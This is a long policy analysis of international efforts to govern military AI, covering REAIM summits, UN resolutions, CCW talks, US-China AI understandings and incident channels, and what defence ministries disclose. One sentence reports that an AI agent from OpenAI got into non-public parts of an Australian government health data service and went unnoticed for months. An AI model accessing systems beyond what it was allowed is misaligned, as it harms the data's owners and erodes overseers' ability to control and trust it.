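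The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which take place outside the UN. More states endorsed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, than the one from the first, but support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, put the count at 40 three weeks later. The official list, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since reached 45, about a quarter fewer than in Seoul. Neither the United States nor China is on it, although at least one of them endorsed each earlier document.

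Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland and a delay of several months that made the process lose momentum. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the summit, gave a reason more relevant to armed forces, saying that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

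The document isn't very concrete by most standards. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment and robust testing. States are to share information on their national oversight arrangements, but only "where consistent with national security". An expert commission attached to the summits made five core recommendations in 2025, and RSIS finds only two of them in the text. The drafters left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. The document lost signatures even though the drafters had dropped the most demanding ideas.

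### The American switch at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, according to the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The United States voted yes. A year later the Assembly adopted the next one by 167 votes to 5, but the United States voted no. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the other four opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China is not listed as opposing or abstaining, so it either voted yes or didn't vote.

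The main new element in the 2025 resolution, the three-day meeting in Geneva, was modest, but American diplomats made clear that they were worried about what might follow. They told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American "warfighters". They also warned that UN decisions on AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

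The sponsors addressed this fear before the vote. The Dutch delegate, introducing the text on behalf of 63 co-sponsors, said, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. States would define the goal together as their understanding grew. The Dutch presumably meant to reassure governments that nobody had already prepared a treaty. But an administration that expects talks to grow into a regime is unlikely to be reassured, because the talks would have no agreed limit.

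Few other states followed the United States in its opposition. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, on the South Korean government's website, that the First Committee adopted a third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour. That is more than either count for the previous year's committee vote. The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which would continue what the sponsors began in Geneva. The total in favour doesn't show how the United States voted, but a longer process would have given it little reason to change its position. By early December the full Assembly had begun voting on the committee's texts.

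A yes vote can also come with reservations, so the 167 governments that voted for the resolution on military AI do not necessarily agree on what the rules are. India (2025) supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on two of its paragraphs. It accepts that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, but not that human rights law creates obligations there as well.

A separate series of resolutions deals with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Support has been high and fairly steady. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported 161 yes votes in committee in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), 156 in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and most recently 163 in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

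In the UN General Assembly's December 2024 vote on lethal autonomous weapons, 3 countries voted against and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In the December 2025 vote, 6 voted against and 7 abstained, including China, Poland and Türkiye, according to the record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

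Mexico's new 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command did much worse. The Assembly used it to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

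Britain, France and the United States told members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and Washington and Beijing have endorsed the same principle between themselves. These nine governments refused to have the Assembly demand human control of them, which doesn't mean they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The wording may also have contributed to their refusal, since the demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and nuclear powers don't like to describe their arsenals as temporary.

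Several of their allies did not vote for the resolution either. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained, saying it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, a repost of a report by Japanese broadcaster NHK.

### Two meetings in Geneva

The United States did not attend the talks on military AI that it had voted against, which took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. Speakers discussed the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used that spring to help identify targets in Iran.

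Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and voluntary pledges, but agreed on none of them. Klare described Russia's representative as "adamantly opposed" to anything binding, though participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to use the following months to consider next steps for the General Assembly.

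The main open question was whether those steps should include a standing forum. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the June talks could lead to a single permanent forum in place of the present patchwork, but expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. Klare doesn't list which delegations spoke for or against one. The sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, later showed support for something lasting by writing the structured dialogue into their October resolution. Russia's position is less clear, because it opposed binding measures in June but could still accept a permanent forum.

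The other meeting was the Review Conference of the CCW, the UN convention that hosts the negotiations on autonomous weapons. It lasted five days and ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 after a night of bargaining, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the CCW decides by consensus, so each of its 128 parties has a veto.

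The legal news service Jurist reports that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules, and campaigners complained that the text had been watered down.

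Reports differ somewhat on whom to blame. Jurist names the United States and Russia, the summary of CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) adds Israel, and AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) mainly blames Russia. This is hard to settle because decisions require consensus. Once one state has objected, others that dislike a treaty can stay quiet and let it take the criticism, so more states probably oppose a treaty than say so openly. However, the United States and Russia could also have vetoed the drafting mandate but did not.

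The 98 states are also far fewer than the 163 that had voted for the autonomous weapons resolution that autumn. Some of the difference arises because a campaign group can count only governments that have made their views known. The rest probably comes from governments that are happy for others to be urged to negotiate but are less sure they want to be bound themselves.

### Three kinds of objection

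American and Russian diplomats often vote the same way on military AI, but for nearly opposite reasons.

The United States objects to the UN having a role in AI of any kind. In February 2026 it also opposed the civilian scientific panel on AI, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, according to AP (2026). It has opposed UN texts on many other subjects too. Bjertén and Varella record that in 2025 it forced votes on texts about development, the environment and weapons in space that had previously passed by consensus, and cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty. A year later the committee adopted a resolution on illegal small arms by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States against, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026) reports. The committee had adopted the same resolution without a vote from 2022 to 2025.

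The United States also votes against small arms controls and environmental norms, so its objections are not only about targeting software. Its "no" vote on military AI is therefore weaker evidence that it wants to hide its programmes than it would be if considered alone.

Russia does not object to the UN discussing AI in general. In November 2026 it sponsored a resolution on AI governance, which a UN committee approved by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the text's supporters wanted a digital future free from the diktat of a few countries and corporations. The resolution leaves out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), so Russia's objection is to the military subject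 matter.

At the CCW conference, Russian diplomats argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. They also cited an earlier paper in which Russia insisted on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia weakened the first argument by voting against the 2024 General Assembly resolution, which affirmed that existing law applies to military AI. It may have objected to the resolution's reference to human rights law, but India had the same difficulty in 2025 and abstained on only two paragraphs, voting for the rest.

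China's position is the hardest of the three to determine. In a 2021 position paper, it urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and called for weapons to remain under human control. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies want such a weapon, so a ban based on this description would restrict China very little.

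Chinese diplomats also use UN debates on security to attack limits on technology exports. On 4 December 2026 the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the UN General Assembly's adoption of a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. Wan and Cao (2026) report in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that Guo also condemned the abuse of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". The resolution is about civilian access, but chips also have military uses, so easier access to them would help the Chinese army.

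After A Coruña, a Beijing Daily reporter wrote that Washington had declined to sign because rules might slow its deployment of military AI and erode its lead. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives the article in English. The reporter's account of American motives is plausible, but it is less useful for explaining why China, which is trying to catch up, didn't sign either, unless China also wants to avoid restrictions.

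The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, offered a reason that could explain both. He told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones observing them. That describes a treaty with binding limits better than it describes the A Coruña document, because a signatory that later felt disadvantaged could ignore the principles without breaking any law. The Netherlands signed even though it has the same rivals to worry about.

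### Do the strongest armed forces refuse most?

Support for these agreements might fall as a state's military AI improves, because the state has more to lose. Any test of this is rough, because there is no agreed ranking of armed forces by AI and some of what a ranking would measure is secret.

The pattern holds fairly well for the countries with the most advanced military AI. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are all missing from Spain's list, and three of the four voted against the 2025 resolution. It doesn't hold for the countries just behind them. Britain, France, South Korea and Türkiye, all with advanced defence industries, endorsed the A Coruña document. Ukraine also endorsed it, and fits the pattern least, because it is using AI-guided drones against a larger enemy and has more reason than almost any other country to reject even voluntary constraints.

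Many states that probably have little military AI to protect have also withheld support. Burundi voted against all three resolutions in December 2025, though it is unlikely to have been protecting an AI programme. Argentina, a minor military power, voted against the nuclear resolution and abstained on the other two. Fifty of the 85 states in A Coruña did not sign, and most of them presumably had little military AI to protect.

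The American record is the strongest evidence against a simple link between a country's military AI capability and its reluctance to join agreements. The Pentagon's AI improved between December 2024 and December 2025, but probably not enough to explain why the United States moved from support to opposition. The change of government is a more likely explanation. If capability decided the matter, the United States should have been the most reluctant party in 2023, but it wrote its own declaration that year while well ahead of other countries.

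Fear of a neighbour may explain some governments' choices that capability does not. Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia or its ally Belarus, are missing from Spain's list of countries that endorsed the A Coruña document. Bjertén and Varella report that all four had recently begun to leave the treaty banning landmines, for reasons that included defence needs and a worsening security environment. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed the document, even though Finland was leaving the landmine treaty too.

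The subject of a text predicts refusal better than the strength of the state. Governments will apparently endorse a broad text but hold back from a narrower one covering the weapons they value most. Britain and France voted against the resolution on nuclear command in December 2025 but later endorsed the A Coruña principles, which cover military AI in general. Pakistan abstained on the nuclear command resolution and later endorsed the same principles. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons and later endorsed the principles too. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states would accept no conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and the organisers of the summits seem to have drawn the same conclusion.

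The type of commitment also affects which states join. At least 126 states voted for the UN's military AI resolution in October 2026 but are not on Spain's list of endorsements. Endorsing 20 principles takes more work than voting for further talks, because officials in the capital have to compare the principles with national policy, and the defence ministry gets a chance to object. Many small states probably had no objection and never got round to endorsing them. Still, the 45 endorsements are likely a better guide than the 171 votes to what armed forces will tolerate, because defence ministers attend REAIM summits, while foreign ministries usually handle UN votes.

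### Refusing a forum and refusing to cooperate

The United States rejected a UN role but said in the same statement that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". It later did so with China, agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is more than any of the UN texts would have required of it.

The A Coruña summit is evidence against taking the offer at face value. REAIM is outside the UN, and the United States had endorsed both of its earlier documents but did not sign the third, which suggests that the venue was not the whole problem. The United States has also accepted a UN forum on cybersecurity, although its armed forces use cyber technology heavily. In 2025 its diplomats joined the consensus on a resolution about the new UN mechanism and said they recognised its significance, while complaining about possible costs and references to gender.

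UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026. Its director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received funds from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two of these five donors had voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. A donation gives a government early knowledge of what others are thinking without committing it to anything, which may be why governments donate.

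The forums that the great powers accept give them a veto. In the CCW, Russia and the United States can each block any result they dislike, and neither has left. In the General Assembly they can be outvoted but can't block a resolution, and one that passes over their objections becomes a standard that others can quote against them. No state can be outvoted at REAIM, but its hosts write a text and publish the names of those who sign, so a large military power has to accept other people's wording or be conspicuously absent. Talks between two governments give each the surest veto, which may partly explain why Washington and Beijing have been readier to make promises to each other than to the other members of the UN.

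## What the United States and China have agreed between themselves

The United States and China have announced three understandings on AI since 2024. Only the first, on nuclear weapons, concerns a military subject in both governments' accounts. Outsiders know of all three from the separate summaries each government gave of the leaders' meetings, so much of the evidence consists of small differences in wording.

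### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after their leaders met in San Francisco in 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports very limited consensus and no material outcome. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch. The talks focused on military applications, and the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

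The first understanding came in Lima that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary quoted by Lonergan. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, reports the same commitment and a promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment covers the decision to fire but not software that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response, although a president with ten minutes to decide might depend heavily on such software.

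The two sides also agreed at one point to hold video calls between theatre commanders and a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. CCTV News lists no second round before May 2026. That month, Trump visited Beijing and the leaders agreed to hold AI talks again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

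The September agreement grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site. Chinese state radio said the first AI discussion took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The talks came two days after CNN revealed the chatbot error that had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Huxiu suggests the two events are connected, but neither government has said so, and the leaders had already agreed in May to talk about AI.

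After Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House published the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's foreign ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both lists of outcomes announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy had noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

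Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The first standard is broader, because it would cover a drone choosing between two trucks, whereas the second would exempt most drones.

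Xiong (2026) reproduces Xinhua's own account of the Shenzhen meeting in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In it, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about military operations.

### The two accounts compared

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Who reports it |
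|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | The same | Both |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | Both |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Both, with different wording |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Both |
| Name of the technology | The leaders chose "super intelligence" | Still "AI" | United States only |
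| Topics for the dialogue | Checks before release, human authority over consequential decisions | No such list | United States only |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Unclear | The armed forces will sign one as soon as possible | China, at least |
| Military operations, November 2026 | No autonomous "major military actions" | AI stays under human control | United States only, for the military part |

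ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which match almost word for word except in their name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua's Shenzhen account uses that term when reporting Trump's words but "AI" when reporting Xi's, which suggests that Xinhua used it more out of courtesy than agreement.

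The row on the memorandum is uncertain because of how the Associated Press reported it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which carries the agency's report, credits both governments with speeding up work on military crisis communication, but attributes the memorandum to the Chinese foreign ministry. The Chinese text, which the army's news site also published, puts the memorandum in a separate paragraph after the eight outcomes and doesn't connect it to AI.

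China's silence on Bessent's military point is hard to explain, because human control of weapons has been in Chinese position papers since 2021 and repeating it would have conceded nothing new. Perhaps Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into a more specific one, or perhaps Chinese officials didn't want to publish a statement on military operations without the army's approval. There is a precedent for such a mismatch. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the summaries of the May summit and found that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability", a difference Liu called a "mutually useful ambiguity".

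### Who was in the room

It isn't clear whether the exchange due by November took place. Huxiu had expected it in Shenzhen that month, but the governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, which might count as an "exchange" on a generous reading, although Xinhua doesn't describe it as a session of the new dialogue.

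No session has been confirmed, so there is no list of participants, and defence officials are hard to find in the meetings that did take place. Xinhua named three Chinese officials at the White House meeting in September: Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office, the foreign minister Wang Yi, and He Lifeng. For the Shenzhen meeting, it named the same three and Huang Kunming, the party secretary of the surrounding province. That list ends with "and others", so a military officer may also have been present. In Geneva in 2024, the co-chairs came from the Chinese foreign ministry, the State Department and the White House. The supporting Chinese agencies that Geopolitechs names deal with science, economic planning, the internet and industry.

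A practical drawback of having Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks is that they can set up a channel but can't order military officers to use it. As treasury secretary, Bessent doesn't learn of a targeting failure unless the Pentagon tells him. He Lifeng is even further from that information, because the Chinese army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, not the government in which he serves.

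### How an incident channel works

To use an incident channel, officials need to know which events to report, which office reports them and how fast, and what the recipient should do. Bessent has promised that either side will be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes found no public statement on staffing, what counts as a reportable incident or what happens after an alert. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in the autumn that the channel was already running. But in November Bessent was still talking about setting it up, so it may consist of contact details without procedures.

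The hardest question is what counts as an incident. Huxiu reports that the two sides disagree over who decides whether an event seriously threatens national security, and that Beijing doesn't want Washington to set the threshold alone. If each side decides for itself what to report, armed forces can easily accept the channel and leave out whatever embarrasses them. A shared list of reportable events would be more reliable, but drafting it would reveal which failures each side worries about.

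The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents had a clearer threshold, requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. AI failures have no equivalent of a detonation. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy share this concern about AI-enabled cyber incidents.

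How quickly one government can warn another about an AI incident depends on when the sender finds out about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government health data service. The company noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to CCTV News. Even if a government channel had delivered that warning within minutes, it would have arrived almost three months after the incident.

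A warning can give the time, the place, the general type of system and an assurance that nobody intended the event, without describing the model, its training or the cause of the failure. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who similarly suggests that cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. But the recipient has less reason to believe a warning that contains less information.

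### A drone on the wrong side of a boundary

Suppose an American surveillance drone is flying off the Chinese coast when jamming cuts its radio link. Its navigation software misidentifies a headland and turns the drone towards land. At 300 kilometres an hour, it will cross China's 22 kilometres of territorial sea in under five minutes. Chinese radar operators will probably know where it is before its crew does.

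Once the crew works out what has happened, somebody has to decide whether to report it. An officer might reasonably doubt that a navigation program is the kind of AI that Bessent and He Lifeng had in mind. If it is reported, the report goes up through the Pentagon to whichever office runs the channel, then to a Chinese counterpart, and then down to the commander responsible for that stretch of coast. This will take far longer than five minutes, which is too long to save the drone.

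A message could still affect what happens next. A Chinese commander who has just shot down an intruding US drone may suspect that it was testing the defences before an attack, and may consider striking the ship that launched it. A useful message would say that the drone was unarmed and off course, that no other aircraft is following it, and that Washington won't retaliate for its loss.

The Chinese commander has good reason to doubt this message, because a government that had sent the drone deliberately would also blame the software. Flight logs might resolve the doubt, but they would also show how the drone behaves under jamming, which armies particularly want to hide. It would be better for the sender to promise something the other side can check with its own radar, such as grounding all drones of the same type in the area for 48 hours. That would reveal nothing about the software, and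 it would be inconvenient enough to be believable.

If the drone had turned back a kilometre short of Chinese airspace, nobody else would have noticed the error and the Americans would have had little reason to report it, even though the faulty software would still be in every other drone of that type. The channel is therefore likely to carry news of accidents that the other side already knows about.

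### Cold War precedents

The dialogue and the channel lack verification and would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance of power between them, so Lonergan counts them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Lonergan sees both governments as torn between wanting to lead in AI and fearing what it could do in a nuclear crisis. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's five-year plan aims at the "commanding heights" of technology. China also worries about what AI might do to the party's hold on power, so its officials may bring a different list of risks to the dialogue.

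The best-known precedent is the hotline between Moscow and Washington. The two governments signed the agreement for it in June 1963, after their leaders' messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, and it opened that August. CCTV News points out that the hotline was an encrypted telegraph link, although it is famous as the red telephone. Neither side had to disclose anything about its weapons to use it, and armed forces would find an AI channel that only carried messages just as easy to accept.

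The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 demanded more of the armed forces. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another and had sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, banned simulated attacks on its ships and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents. The agreement restricted behaviour without limiting the number of ships, and the two navies kept it going even in years when relations were very bad.

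A maritime-style agreement would suit the parts of military AI that outsiders can see, such as how near an uncrewed vessel may come to a crewed one. A captain could likewise see whether a Soviet destroyer had come too close. Such an agreement would not suit Bessent's rule on human involvement, because no outsider can see whether a human approved a strike or merely clicked on what the software proposed.

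Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer a US-Chinese precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Beijing has tended to treat military contact as a benefit of good relations and to withdraw it when relations worsen, so a channel on those terms could stop working in the crisis it was meant for.

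### What American and Chinese experts propose

Experts from the two countries have been talking to each other for longer than their governments have. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two states could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on acceptable use for technologies that are hard to inspect.

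Unofficial talks have covered some of the same topics. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, participants discussed how to rank AI risks, worked on a shared understanding of "loss of control", and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on the Lima statement. This work is useful because two governments can't agree on what to report until they use the same terms for it.

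A paper from the same Tsinghua centre recommends that the official dialogue start with misuse by non-state actors, including measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. Neither military would have to reveal much, because the talks would concern threats from others, so progress there would be little evidence of whether the armed forces would discuss their own systems.

*US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports a more ambitious proposal from Robin Geiss of UNIDIR. Geiss called a global convention unrealistic for now and proposed a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define and which he would like Washington and Beijing to take up. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel at the same event, agreed that the two powers should lead instead of waiting for Europe. Because a moratorium would be a real limit, each side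 would want proof that the other was observing it.

### A first step or a free promise

Optimists can point to the widening scope of the talks. The leaders began with nuclear launch and, if Bessent is right, have moved on to major military operations, and their armed forces are due to sign a separate memorandum. The talks also continued after US agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of copying American models by training on their output. Chinese officials still came to New York twelve days later, according to Huxiu. Greer had helped by keeping chip export controls off the agenda.

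The other reading is that both sides promised only what they already meant to do. Few generals want software to start a major operation without them, so both countries would probably have acted as the Shenzhen understanding requires even without agreeing to it. The understanding also hasn't visibly slowed either country's military use of AI. Earlier in 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", and nothing Bessent described would stop that.

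The second reading fits better so far, because no named defence official has taken part, China has not confirmed the military half of the November understanding, and neither side could detect a violation by the other. The incident channel is a partial exception, because an honest report puts the sender at some disadvantage. If the Pentagon or the Chinese army ever used the channel to admit a failure that the other side had not noticed, that would be better evidence of willingness to cooperate than all three statements so far.

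## What defence ministries disclose about their AI, and what outsiders have found out

Neither the United States nor China has publicly reported any use of their incident channel. But both disclose some of their military AI at home, because they have to buy it, staff it and, in the American case, persuade Congress to pay for it. Reporters, auditors and judges have found out more. These disclosures and findings are better evidence of how armed forces behave than their governments' statements at summits, but there are far more of them for the United States than for any other country.

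### What the Pentagon publishes

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is fairly open about its rules. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, rewritten in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most weapons that could select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before troops receive them. The department has not published a list of the weapons that passed, failed or got a waiver. A 2024 law requires yearly reports on such approvals, but they go to the defence committees of Congress.

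Some of the spending is public too. For the 2026 fiscal year, the department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own budget category. Contract announcements give the supplier and the maximum price. But the government publishes only the total of the military intelligence budget, which probably pays for much of the software that analyses images and intercepted communications.

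White House rules require civilian agencies to publish yearly lists of how they use AI, but exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon has had trouble counting its AI projects even for its own purposes. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the department had identified at least 685 AI projects, excluding classified projects and anything funded from operating budgets.

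The best-documented system in use is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video, intercepts and written reports on one map. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like targets, and language models help staff search and summarise the rest. An officer can then match a proposed target with a weapon and send the pairing to a commander for approval. All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Pentagon now also uses it for supply chains and budgets.

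Officers talk readily about Maven's speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of an army corps conducted with its cooperation, reported that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Figures on Maven's mistakes are much rarer. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, or less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has surely improved since, but outsiders can't say by how much. Green and Long's tests would predict this readiness to publicise speed but not errors.

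### Fewer people to do the testing

Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check that weapons work before the armed forces rely on them. The office still reports publicly and released its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. But in May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 employees at the time, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some accounts make the cut look larger because they start from the 126 civilian posts the office was authorised to fill.

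Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that it streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new equipment. Staff warned that the armed services could use such tracks to avoid legally required tests.

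Secret programmes are particularly hard to oversee. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office needs additional secure rooms for that work. Even officials with the right clearance need a secure place to read classified test results.

These audits cover weapons in general, and AI needs more testing than most. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's own Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. The main independent testing office has roughly halved while its job has become harder. This would also hurt foreign monitors, because the easiest evidence for a government to share is a test report it has already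 written.

### Reading the Chinese army's purchase notices

China publishes a yearly total for its defence budget with little breakdown, and it has no public auditor like the GAO. Foreign researchers have learned most from the online notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invites companies to bid for many of its purchases.

For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about one in 200. The contracts covered intelligence analysis software, uncrewed vehicles, predictive maintenance, training simulations and target recognition. They estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but this required big assumptions about purchases they couldn't see. Most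 of the suppliers were fairly young private companies, and few were on American sanctions lists.

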